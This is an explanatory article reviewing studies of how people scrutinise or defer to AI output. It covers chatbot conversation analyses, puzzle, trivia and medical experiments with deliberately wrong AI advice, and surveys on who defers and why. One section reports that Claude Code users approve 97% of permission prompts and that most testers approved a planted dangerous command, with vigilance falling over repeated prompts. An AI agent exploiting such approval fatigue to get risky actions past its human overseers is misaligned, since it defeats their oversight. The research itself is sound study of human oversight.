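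Anthropic suggests that users may ask fewer questions about polished work because it looks finished. It also offers two less worrying explanations: facts may matter less in designing a web page than in analysing a legal question, and users may test an artifact outside the chat, for instance by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it shows only what users typed to Claude.

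For the same reason, the 8.7% who checked facts cannot be compared with the 56% of employees in the Melbourne survey who said they usually verify AI output. Many conversations also have no important fact to check or faulty reasoning to question, and Anthropic did not count how many. If Claude usually reasoned well, a user who questioned every piece of bad reasoning would still do so in only a few conversations.

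At least one newsroom has misread these small differences. In *Only 3.1% of AI users question the codes, documents produced by AI* (2026), the Indian news site ThePrint mistook the 3.1-point gap for the rate at which users question AI-produced code and documents, which was actually 13%.

Independent researchers found more scrutiny by users when they counted answers instead of conversations. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed two public collections, one of conversations people had shared from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and one of ChatGPT conversations whose users had agreed to their release. They paired each answer with the user's next message and kept the 368,644 pairs in which the user responded to something checkable. An AI model then sorted the replies. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of these pairs,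 and carried on without visible doubt in the rest.

This figure is probably higher than Anthropic's partly because Biswas and Lin left out answers that gave the user nothing to check and counted every objection, right or wrong. They also had to leave out the last answer in each conversation, since no reply followed it. That answer may well be the one the user used.

Biswas and Lin also found that how often users questioned answers varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. This group included 14.0% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help, 12.4% of those that began with a search for information and 5.2% of those about writing.

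The high rate of disputed answers in technical help seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that users question artifacts less, since technical help often involves code. Both could be true. Code that fails produces an error message, which a flawed paragraph does not, and a user who reports the failure to the chatbot would count as disputing its answer. The high rate may therefore show that mistakes in code are easier to notice, rather than that programmers are warier. Even together, the topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation predicted users' reactions only slightly better than chance.

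*The Decision to Verify* (2026) recorded participants' visits to web pages as well as their chats. Participants answered six questions with a chatbot available and could look at other pages. They did most of their fact-checking on pages unrelated to AI, where 82 participants checked all six questions and 63 checked none. A researcher with only the chat logs would have missed most of this checking and could have mistaken some of the most careful participants for the least careful.

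The split between people who always check and people who never do also helps explain why large groups gave opposite answers in the surveys. It suggests that checking is partly a personal habit. But people who intend to check don't always do so. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) compared people who researched a topic with ChatGPT or with Google. The ChatGPT users' written reflections described only seven instances of checking accuracy. Three more mentioned an intention to verify something but described no attempt to do so. Someone who intends to check might well say in a survey that they do.

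### Approving an AI's actions

Newer AI systems also act on the user's behalf, so people may be asked to approve actions as well as recommendations. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can edit files and run commands on a computer. In its manual mode, it asks permission first. It can also present a plan for a larger piece of work and ask the user to accept it, and each of the user's answers leaves a record.

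According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic published these figures in August 2026 to support replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to stress how little attention people pay to the prompts.

Most commands are harmless, so the 97% doesn't by itself show inattention. The 39% doesn't show that people catch more errors in plans, either. A programmer may reject a sound plan because they would rather do the work another way, whereas few people have a preference about the command that lists the files in a folder. Still, the contrast makes it hard to argue that users simply accept whatever Claude proposes. They often push back when given a readable choice about the direction of their work, but almost never when interrupted with a question about a single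 step.

Anthropic also tested whether people would notice a bad command. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. The other 910 approved it, which is an error of commission.

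The result may not carry over to ordinary work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in it could do real damage. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which would normally make people more careful. A programmer with years of work saved on the computer might read the prompts more closely, or might trust a familiar tool even more.

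Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Users of the tool reject 3% of all permission prompts. The testers and users are different groups, but a reviewer who rejected 3% of prompts at random would also stop 3% of the dangerous ones, so the late testers did little better than random rejection at that rate.

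This is probably at least partly due to attention wearing off with repetition. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people rather than the same person at different times. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the command appeared. If it came late mainly in sessions with many prompts, the late group could have included more people who click through prompts quickly and would have missed the command at any point.

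In the longer conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, users questioned about the same share of answers near the end as near the beginning, so scrutiny does not fade with every kind of repetition. This may be because chatbot users have to read at least some of each new answer to write a sensible reply, whereas a permission prompt looks much like the one before it and can be dismissed with a single keystroke. The decline among Anthropic's testers is therefore better evidence about repeated approvals than about long use of AI in general. A survey would probably miss this decline, because a worker who says they check AI output "most of the time" is giving one answer for both the first approval of the day and the fiftieth.

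## How often do people follow an AI that is wrong?

When people choose to ask a chatbot about a reasoning puzzle and it gives a wrong answer, they accept it about three-quarters of the time. Many of them would have got the puzzle wrong anyway, so the chatbot doesn't cause all of these mistakes. Results for medical professionals vary more, from 7% of decisions changed for the worse to a majority of scans misread, partly because researchers calculate the rates differently.

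Anthropic's coding testers each encountered one planted error. Other researchers have had a chatbot give wrong answers half the time, or nearly all the time, to see how its mistakes affect what people believe and how sure they feel.

### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people completed 9,593 trials, each an attempt by one person at one puzzle. Shaw and Nave adapted seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

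In the first experiment, 359 people worked through the puzzles in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 had no AI. The other 238 had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) built into the page with each puzzle and could use it as much as they liked or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time.

People with access to an AI chat opened it for just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Including the puzzles where they didn't open the chat, they solved 71.0% when the AI was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, compared with 45.8% for people without AI.

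Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, people with the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0 on average, compared with 65.3 for people without AI. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not reliably less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt AI output with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave contrasts it with using a calculator, which does the sum while "human reasoning stays in charge". But the experiment recorded people's answers, not how they reached them, so someone who worked through the bat-and-ball problem alone, made the usual mistake of answering 10 cents and then saw the chatbot agree would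 still count as surrendering.

The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that people accept wrong AI answers 80% of the time. That rate applies only to puzzles on which people chose to ask the chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, people asked it on 52.8% of puzzles and so followed a wrong answer on about 42%.

The number of mistakes the chatbot caused is smaller still. Its wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all the puzzles it got wrong. If the chatbot had no effect when people didn't open the chat, the whole loss came from the 52.8% of these puzzles on which they consulted it, where accuracy must have fallen by about 27 points. So for every 100 times people consulted the chatbot when it was wrong, they followed it about 80 times and made about 27 more mistakes than they would have made alone. Most of the other times they followed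 it, they would have been wrong anyway.

People working alone solved fewer than half the puzzles, so a loss of 27 points means that people lost more than half of the right answers they would otherwise have given by consulting the chatbot when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave did not ask for an answer before people opened the chat, so nobody can say which individuals abandoned a correct one.

People with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles when averaged over right and wrong advice, slightly more than people without it. The chatbot was wrong half the time and still did not lower the overall score, which is one reason deferring to a much more accurate assistant can be sensible.

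### Time limits, payment and feedback

Shaw and Nave ran two more experiments to find out what changes these rates. Participants could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, chosen at random, which served as the comparison. In one experiment, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. In the other, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right.

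| Condition | Solved without AI | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 |
| No time limit | 46.9% | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 |
| 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 |
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 |

The follow rates cover only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. The last column, calculated from those rates, shows how well people told right advice from wrong, with random guessing scoring zero. In ordinary conditions, people scored only a little above zero. They followed most of the chatbot's advice and were only modestly more likely to follow it when it was right.

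The time limit mainly made people worse at the puzzles and did not make them follow wrong advice more often. Among people who used the chat at least twice, the share of puzzles solved when the chatbot was wrong fell from 20.4% without a limit to 12.1% with one. When the chatbot was right, they solved 71.3% even in 30 seconds, more than twice the share that people solved alone in the same time. The negative d′ probably means little, because Shaw and Nave found no reliable difference between the limit's effects on how often people followed right and wrong advice, and people who ran out of time may have been counted as rejecting a right answer they hadn't managed to type.

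Payment and feedback worked much better. People rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, up from 20.0%, and followed slightly more of the right ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart. Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so their separate effects are unknown. Feedback also showed people within a few puzzles that the chatbot was unreliable, whereas someone who asks it about a tax rule may not find out for months.

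Even so, wrong advice lowered scores more among these motivated people, who had solved more puzzles on their own to begin with. They solved 64.2% of the puzzles alone but only 45.5% when the chatbot was wrong, a loss of nearly 19 percentage points. In the group without payment or feedback, the loss was about 12 points, from 42.4% to 30.7%.

People in this experiment also rated their confidence after every puzzle. Their ratings averaged 82.2 when the chatbot was available and 77.5 when it was not, and were about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. Higher ratings still went with more correct answers, but they were a poor sign of whether the chatbot had misled someone.

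Across all three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected its answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. When people received payment and feedback, the share of wrong answers they adopted fell to 57.9%, and the share they rejected and then solved correctly rose to 37.1%.

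### When people could say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether AI changes people's willingness to decline a question when they don't know the answer. Each person got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline any of them.

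Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions the AI would probably get wrong, about details such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, because language models learn mostly from text and people rarely write about such things. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, answered almost every question incorrectly. In the first experiment, the live model failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so after that they showed people answers it had given earlier.

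In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat of that experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. Marcoccia and colleagues then paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one and gave nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

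| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Same, with money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, no confidence ratings | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Same, with money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Same, with money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

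When people could ask for advice, had no money at stake and gave no confidence ratings, the share of questions they answered wrongly rose from 40% without AI to 87% with it. About 30 of those 47 extra percentage points came from questions people would otherwise have declined to answer, and about 17 from questions they would have answered correctly. Across the experiments, access to the AI reduced the number of correct answers by about two thirds when no money was at stake.

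Putting small sums of money at stake helped a little. People asked for advice on 4.5 questions instead of 5.3 and declined somewhat more often. But at the rates in the table, a person with the AI would still lose about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but it did not reliably do so in any experiment. So people seem to have responded to the stakes while still trusting the advice too much.

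People with the AI were also far more confident. With no money at stake, they rated their confidence at 75.9 out of 100 on average, compared with 29.6 for people without it. Asking for these ratings may have encouraged guessing, since people without the AI declined fewer questions in the experiment that did so than in the others.

Sensible delegation could explain some of these results, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot because the advice was nearly always wrong. The participants did not know that the AI would get these questions wrong, and a person who has no idea what pet a character owns may reasonably try an assistant that has usually been right about other things. They had less excuse for rating their confidence so highly, or for replacing an answer they knew.

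The experiments also understate how useful AI now is for such questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest question but were often right on the others, so people who followed one of them would have answered many more questions correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues say they were testing the effect of having an answer available, not the accuracy of AI assistants. They have not tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually correct.

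Part of the effect may also come from participants making little effort. The researchers counted blanks and random typing as declining to answer, and the base payment was only 30 pence. Someone who wanted to finish quickly could leave a box empty when working without AI, but could copy the AI's answer when one was available.

Without money at stake, people asked this AI for advice on roughly nine questions in ten, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants asked theirs on just over half of the puzzles. People can work out a puzzle, and its tempting answer may make them feel they don't need help, but they can't deduce the colour of a turtle. How often people consult AI may therefore matter as much as how often they follow it. But people declined just as rarely when the advice appeared without their asking, so the effect did not depend on their choosing to consult the AI.

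### Pathologists, radiologists and physicians

Professionals have more knowledge to help them recognise a wrong answer, and usually more reason to use it. *Stuck on Suggestions* tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this estimate before genetic tests because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again, this time with predictions from an AI system.

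The researchers used the real errors of an image-recognition model instead of planting their own. They trained the model on one collection of breast cancer images and applied it to images from that collection and two others. It was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial mistakes on the rest.

A switch counted as harmful if it moved an expert's estimate from the right side to the wrong side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one common method of DNA sequencing. Across 560 assisted estimates, the experts moved to the AI's side of this threshold 67 times, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong. The harmful switches were about 7% of all assisted estimates. According to the same paper, an earlier review found rates between 6% and 11% in other medical specialties.

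The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate must be higher among cases where harm was possible. But no group repeated the task without AI, and experts often disagree about tumour percentages, so some of the 38 estimates might have crossed the threshold on a second look anyway.

Although harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI than without it. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with ten seconds per image. Both results can hold because even a small change in an estimate counts as a switch if it crosses the 25% threshold, while a large change that stays on one side does not.

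The experts were also better than Shaw and Nave's participants at telling good predictions from bad ones. They gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.74 in their final answer when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Evidently they could often tell when a prediction was wrong, but they did not disregard it completely. Time pressure did not increase the number of harmful switches (19 in each condition), but the answers in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without time pressure.

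A study of mammograms found much greater harm. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Radiologists chose the correct category for about 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right, but only 20% to 46%, depending on their experience, when it was wrong.

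Different ways of counting explain part of the gap between these results and the 7% in pathology. The mammogram figures cover only cases in which the suggestion was wrong, and they compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. The set-up probably matters too, because the radiologists had just seen the system be right ten times in a row, while the pathologists had recorded their own estimates two weeks earlier and saw predictions of mixed quality.

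The closest test of doctors using chatbots is a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients.

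Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%; after statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Physicians with error-free advice ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

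If these averages cover all six patients, they understate the effect of wrong advice, because only three of the recommendations were wrong. If the errors affected only those three cases, the gap in correct first diagnoses for them would be about 29 points rather than 14.

But the trial had no group of physicians without AI, so it can't show how much worse the misled physicians did than unaided ones. Part of the gap between the two groups comes from the benefit of good advice, which the misled group missed. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with wrong advice scored 39.5 points lower than they did with right advice, but only 14.3 points lower than people with no AI. The trial also had no untrained physicians, so the 20 hours of training may have helped without preventing every error. Qazi and colleagues have since tested a display that warns of doubtful recommendations, using the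 same kind of planted errors with 72 physicians and a newer version of ChatGPT.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, an earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), suggests that doctors can also make too little use of good advice. Physicians with an unmodified chatbot did not diagnose significantly better than physicians with conventional resources, although the chatbot did better on its own. If good advice had helped the physicians in Pakistan just as little, most of the gap between their two groups would reflect harm from the planted errors, but the trials differed in their doctors and cases. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did include an unaided baseline and found that wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below that baseline.

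### From planted errors to ordinary use

The AI was wrong far more often in these experiments than it usually is in ordinary use. If a chatbot were wrong on one question in 20 and people treated its errors as they did in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, they would make between one and two extra mistakes for every 100 times they consulted it.

People might respond differently to rarer errors, however. Seeing a chatbot fail repeatedly is a reason to be careful, as the people who received feedback were. Someone who has seen it succeed for weeks has less reason for care and might follow its next mistake more readily than anyone in the laboratory did. The experiments lasted for only a handful of puzzles or questions, so they can't show how large this effect is.

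The errors made by Shaw and Nave's chatbot were also unusual. It gave the wrong answer that intuition suggests, so it reinforced a mistake people were already inclined to make. People might have been more suspicious of an answer that clashed with intuition. But the puzzles were also unusually easy to check, because the questions were short and the arithmetic was simple. As AI improves, its remaining mistakes are likely to occur in harder material, such as a long contract or an unfamiliar area of law, where a user is less likely to notice them.

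Laboratory participants also had fewer ways to check the AI's answers. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone searched elsewhere. At home or at work, people can look up a film still or ask a colleague, but browsing records suggest that people who see AI search summaries seldom open even the cited sources.

Evidence from medical practice suggests that clinicians follow wrong output less often than people using a chatbot to solve puzzles, but still often enough to hurt patients. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms in which software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, about a third of the rate for chatbot puzzles. In 10% of the cases, this led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm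 drugs and blood thinners. The clinicians were experts judging a familiar kind of test, while most people who consult a chatbot ask about things they know less well.

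## Who defers to AI, and why?

People are more likely to accept AI output without much thought when they are confident that the AI can do the task, and less likely when they are confident in their own ability. Knowing a little about AI seems to make people more willing to take its advice than knowing nothing does, and knowing a lot may make them more selective about when they take it. The reasons people defer are harder to establish. There is good evidence that they do it to save effort, some evidence that they judge answers by how they sound, and only weak evidence that they defer to share the blame.

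### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers (people who mainly handle information for a living) who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described three real examples of that use, if possible one where they made something, one where they looked for information and one where they wanted advice. After discarding vague and duplicate answers, the researchers had 936 examples. For each one, workers said whether they had done any critical thinking. They also rated, on five-point scales, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the output.

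Workers said they had thought critically in 555 of the examples, or 59%. They counted more than checking the AI's output as critical thinking, so this isn't a rate of checking. Of the 319 workers, 125 described testing output against objective criteria, such as whether code ran, and 114 described comparing it with outside sources, but 30 described working out what to ask the AI.

Lee and colleagues used a logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a "yes" (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) varied with each factor when the others stayed the same. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, went with odds about half as high (coefficient −0.69). For an example with a 59% chance of a yes, that would mean a drop to about 42%. An extra point of self-confidence went with odds about 30% higher, and an extra point of confidence in evaluating the output with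 odds about 36% higher, though these two results are statistically weaker. Workers who generally reflected on their work also said yes more often.

General trust in AI had no detectable association with critical thinking after controlling for confidence in the AI's ability to do the particular task. But Shaw and Nave found that people with more trust in AI, and people who get less enjoyment from thinking, deferred to their chatbot more often.

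Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their survey does not show that confidence in AI causes people to think less. Thinking less could instead keep confidence high, because people who rarely check the AI's work find few errors. The task could also explain both answers. For example, most people would be confident that a chatbot can make a paragraph sound more professional, and the result needs little thought. Because workers were recalling finished tasks, a good outcome may also have affected both how capable they thought the AI was and how much thinking they remembered doing.

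Workers also explained in their own words what had kept them from thinking critically. Lee and colleagues sorted the reasons into barriers of awareness, motivation and ability:

| Barrier | Reason | Workers who gave it (of 319) |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | They trusted or relied on the AI | 83 |
| Awareness | The task seemed trivial | 55 |
| Awareness | The output was secondary to their goal | 14 |
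| Motivation | They lacked time | 44 |
| Motivation | It was not part of their job | 11 |
| Ability | They could not get the AI to improve its response, or did not know how to improve it | 72 |
| Ability | They could not judge the response | 58 |

Workers gave only the reasons they thought to mention, so more of them may have faced each barrier. The ability barriers affect even people who want to check. One worker pointed out that it is hard to tell whether a translation or a maths solution is right without knowing the subject.

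News reports made the survey sound more alarming than it was. According to Live Science's *Using AI reduces your critical thinking skills, Microsoft study warns*, workers "used no critical thinking whatsoever" for 40% of their tasks. But the 40% is a share of examples that workers picked to fit three categories, not of all their tasks. It also doesn't show that workers accepted 40% of AI output without scrutiny. A worker who read a drafted email, thought it was fine and sent it might well have reported no critical thinking. Some output also needed no scrutiny, such as an image that one worker used only as a visual reference.

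404 Media's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Makes Human Cognition “Atrophied and Unprepared”* reported that the more people use AI at work, the less critical thinking they do, but the study's regression did not include how much people used AI. Berger (2025) also used the headline's phrase "atrophied and unprepared" in *AI might already be warping our brains*. The phrase comes from the study's introduction, where Lee and colleagues summarise an argument that Lisanne Bainbridge made about automation in 1983. The survey did not test anyone's abilities. Microsoft has described the result more carefully, writing that people "may not review outputs as critically" when a task seems low-stakes.

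### Knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied whether people who know more about AI take its advice differently. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The survey included an experiment whose hypotheses they had recorded in advance. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They practised five times with feedback, then completed ten timed rounds with partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice that was randomly right or wrong, and they could change their answer. They were told that the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.

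Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from a short quiz and questions about familiarity and experience. After statistical adjustment, people with the least background had a 20% chance of switching their answer when the advice came from AI. The chance rose to 25% for people with more background and fell to 16% for those with the most.

They compare this curve to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On their account, people who know least about AI are the most averse to it, and people who know slightly more are prone to automation bias. The bias levels off among the most knowledgeable, who can recognise both AI's uses and its limits.

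The curve is shallow, and few participants had high scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, about three quarters scored below 0.31, and the highest score in the published summary is 0.86. At that score, the published coefficients give a 19% chance of switching, almost back to the starting level. The 16% figure seems to be the formula's result for a perfect score, which nobody achieved.

Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so their switching rate isn't a direct measure of automation bias. People in the middle of the scale for AI background may partly have been making more use of good advice. Another of their results suggests that knowledge improves judgment. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in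 AI increased.

In May 2025 researchers repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under from the original 2022 survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Both figures are low partly because they include rounds where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

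Cadets knew more about AI than the public did, but this doesn't seem to explain the difference. In the regression, none of background in AI, trust in AI or practice scores predicted who followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training helped, though they say they can't prove it. The academy may also select more careful people. And by 2025, three years after the public survey, many more people had seen a chatbot make a mistake. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time matters little because identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, but their earlier study found that such knowledge affects how people use the advice.

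The cadets paid more attention than the public to how reliable their adviser was said to be. They switched 8.5% of the time when the AI or analyst was described as extensively tested, and 4.6% when testing was described as still under way. For the public, the description made almost no difference (11.7% and 11.4%).

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. These figures are doubtful. The paper describes the analysis as covering advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but it includes 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, which is about how many easier rounds with AI advice there would be in total. If the analysis includes all those rounds, it counts people who were right at first and kept their answer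 after the AI agreed as having rejected good advice.

### Saving effort

Even someone who knows that they are better than the AI may have a reason to defer to it, because working out an answer takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe this choice with a simple model. A person gains γ for a right answer and loses β for a wrong one. Solving the problem alone costs effort worth λ, and accepting the AI's answer costs nothing. If P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, accepting is worth

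P_AI γ − (1 − P_AI)β,

and solving is worth

P_H γ − (1 − P_H)β − λ.

Accepting is therefore at least as good whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

Suppose a right answer earns six pence, a wrong one loses nothing, and a person values the effort of working out the answer at a penny. Someone who would be right 80% of the time should accept the answer of an AI that is right only about 63% of the time. The gap between the two accuracies is smaller when the stakes are higher, and larger when the problem is harder and so takes more effort.

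Holstein and colleagues tested how pay affects people's reliance on AI. They gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted pictures with suggestions from an AI. When every right answer paid the same, people accepted the AI's suggestion without trying to identify the picture themselves for 50.5% of pictures. When they received a bonus for each right answer they worked out themselves, this fell to 13.0%.

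People evidently deferred partly because they earned nothing extra for effort. But the drop in deference exaggerates how much more thinking they did. People offered the bonus often chose to solve a picture but then gave the AI's answer, and some said they did so to collect the money. The bonus also reduced acceptance of the AI's suggestions from 73.4% to 29.7% on pictures where the AI was better than people.

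People may also overestimate how much effort AI saves. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered studies with 2,691 people on small tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. One group predicted that AI would save an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds when other people did the tasks. On the easier tasks, people with AI took ten seconds longer than people without it, because they had to write a prompt and read the reply. People reported less mental effort with AI, but the reduction was smaller than predicted.

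Using AI also made people more likely to choose it again. After two tasks with AI, people used it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for people who had done the first two tasks alone. Yu and colleagues measured how often people used AI, not how often they accepted its mistakes. Still, someone who saves effort by asking a chatbot to add two numbers probably won't check the sum.

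### Wording that sounds authoritative

When people can't easily check an answer, they may judge it by how it sounds. *The Decision to Verify* describes a study in which several participants considered a chatbot more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". Research summarised in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) suggests that people notice whether a chatbot's answers are consistent more than whether they are correct. The same paper reports that people rely more on answers that come with explanations and less on those that express uncertainty.

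Tone is a less reliable guide to accuracy with language models than with human advisers. People often hesitate when they are unsure, but a model can state an invented fact as fluently as a true one. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) gave bilingual people AI answers to difficult trivia questions in English and another language, worded with different degrees of certainty. It estimated the risk of overreliance by multiplying how often people relied on confidently worded answers by how often the models were overconfident. The risk was highest in Japanese, at nearly 1.6 times the English level. A model can therefore mislead people more in one language than in another, even when they ask the same questions.

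Citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing can also make a chatbot's answer look like an expert's work, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*. Biswas and Lin refer to one experiment in which access to sources may have helped people spot wrong answers, and to another in which citations increased trust even though the sources only weakly supported the answers. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on whether people open the sources.

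Stated credentials seem to matter less. In the nine-country experiment, describing the AI as extensively tested raised the chance of switching by less than two percentage points.

### Advice that confirms a first guess

People have little reason to check advice that agrees with what they already think. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) studied such advice in a self-diagnosis experiment with 81 people, most of them under 35. In each of 648 trials, a participant read about a patient's symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A synthetic voice then recommended a diagnosis and gave a short reason, and the participant chose and rated again. The researchers scripted the recommendations to confirm half of each person's choices and contradict the other half.

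Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the AI contradicted them and 1.2% when it confirmed their choice. Their confidence rose by 0.96 points after confirmation but fell by only 0.09 after contradiction. They took an average of 2.7 seconds to give a final answer when the AI agreed and 6.0 seconds when it disagreed.

Few people would change an answer that an adviser has just confirmed, so the 45.7% mainly reflects how readily people gave way when the adviser disagreed. In the confidence ratings, agreement raised confidence far more than disagreement lowered it, which Röthlingshöfer and colleagues take as evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's beliefs.

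But the average fall of 0.09 combines two opposite changes. People who kept their diagnosis despite the AI lost 0.36 points of confidence, while people who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than in the old one. The people whose confidence the AI shook most probably switched, so the 0.36 may understate how seriously people took the contradiction.

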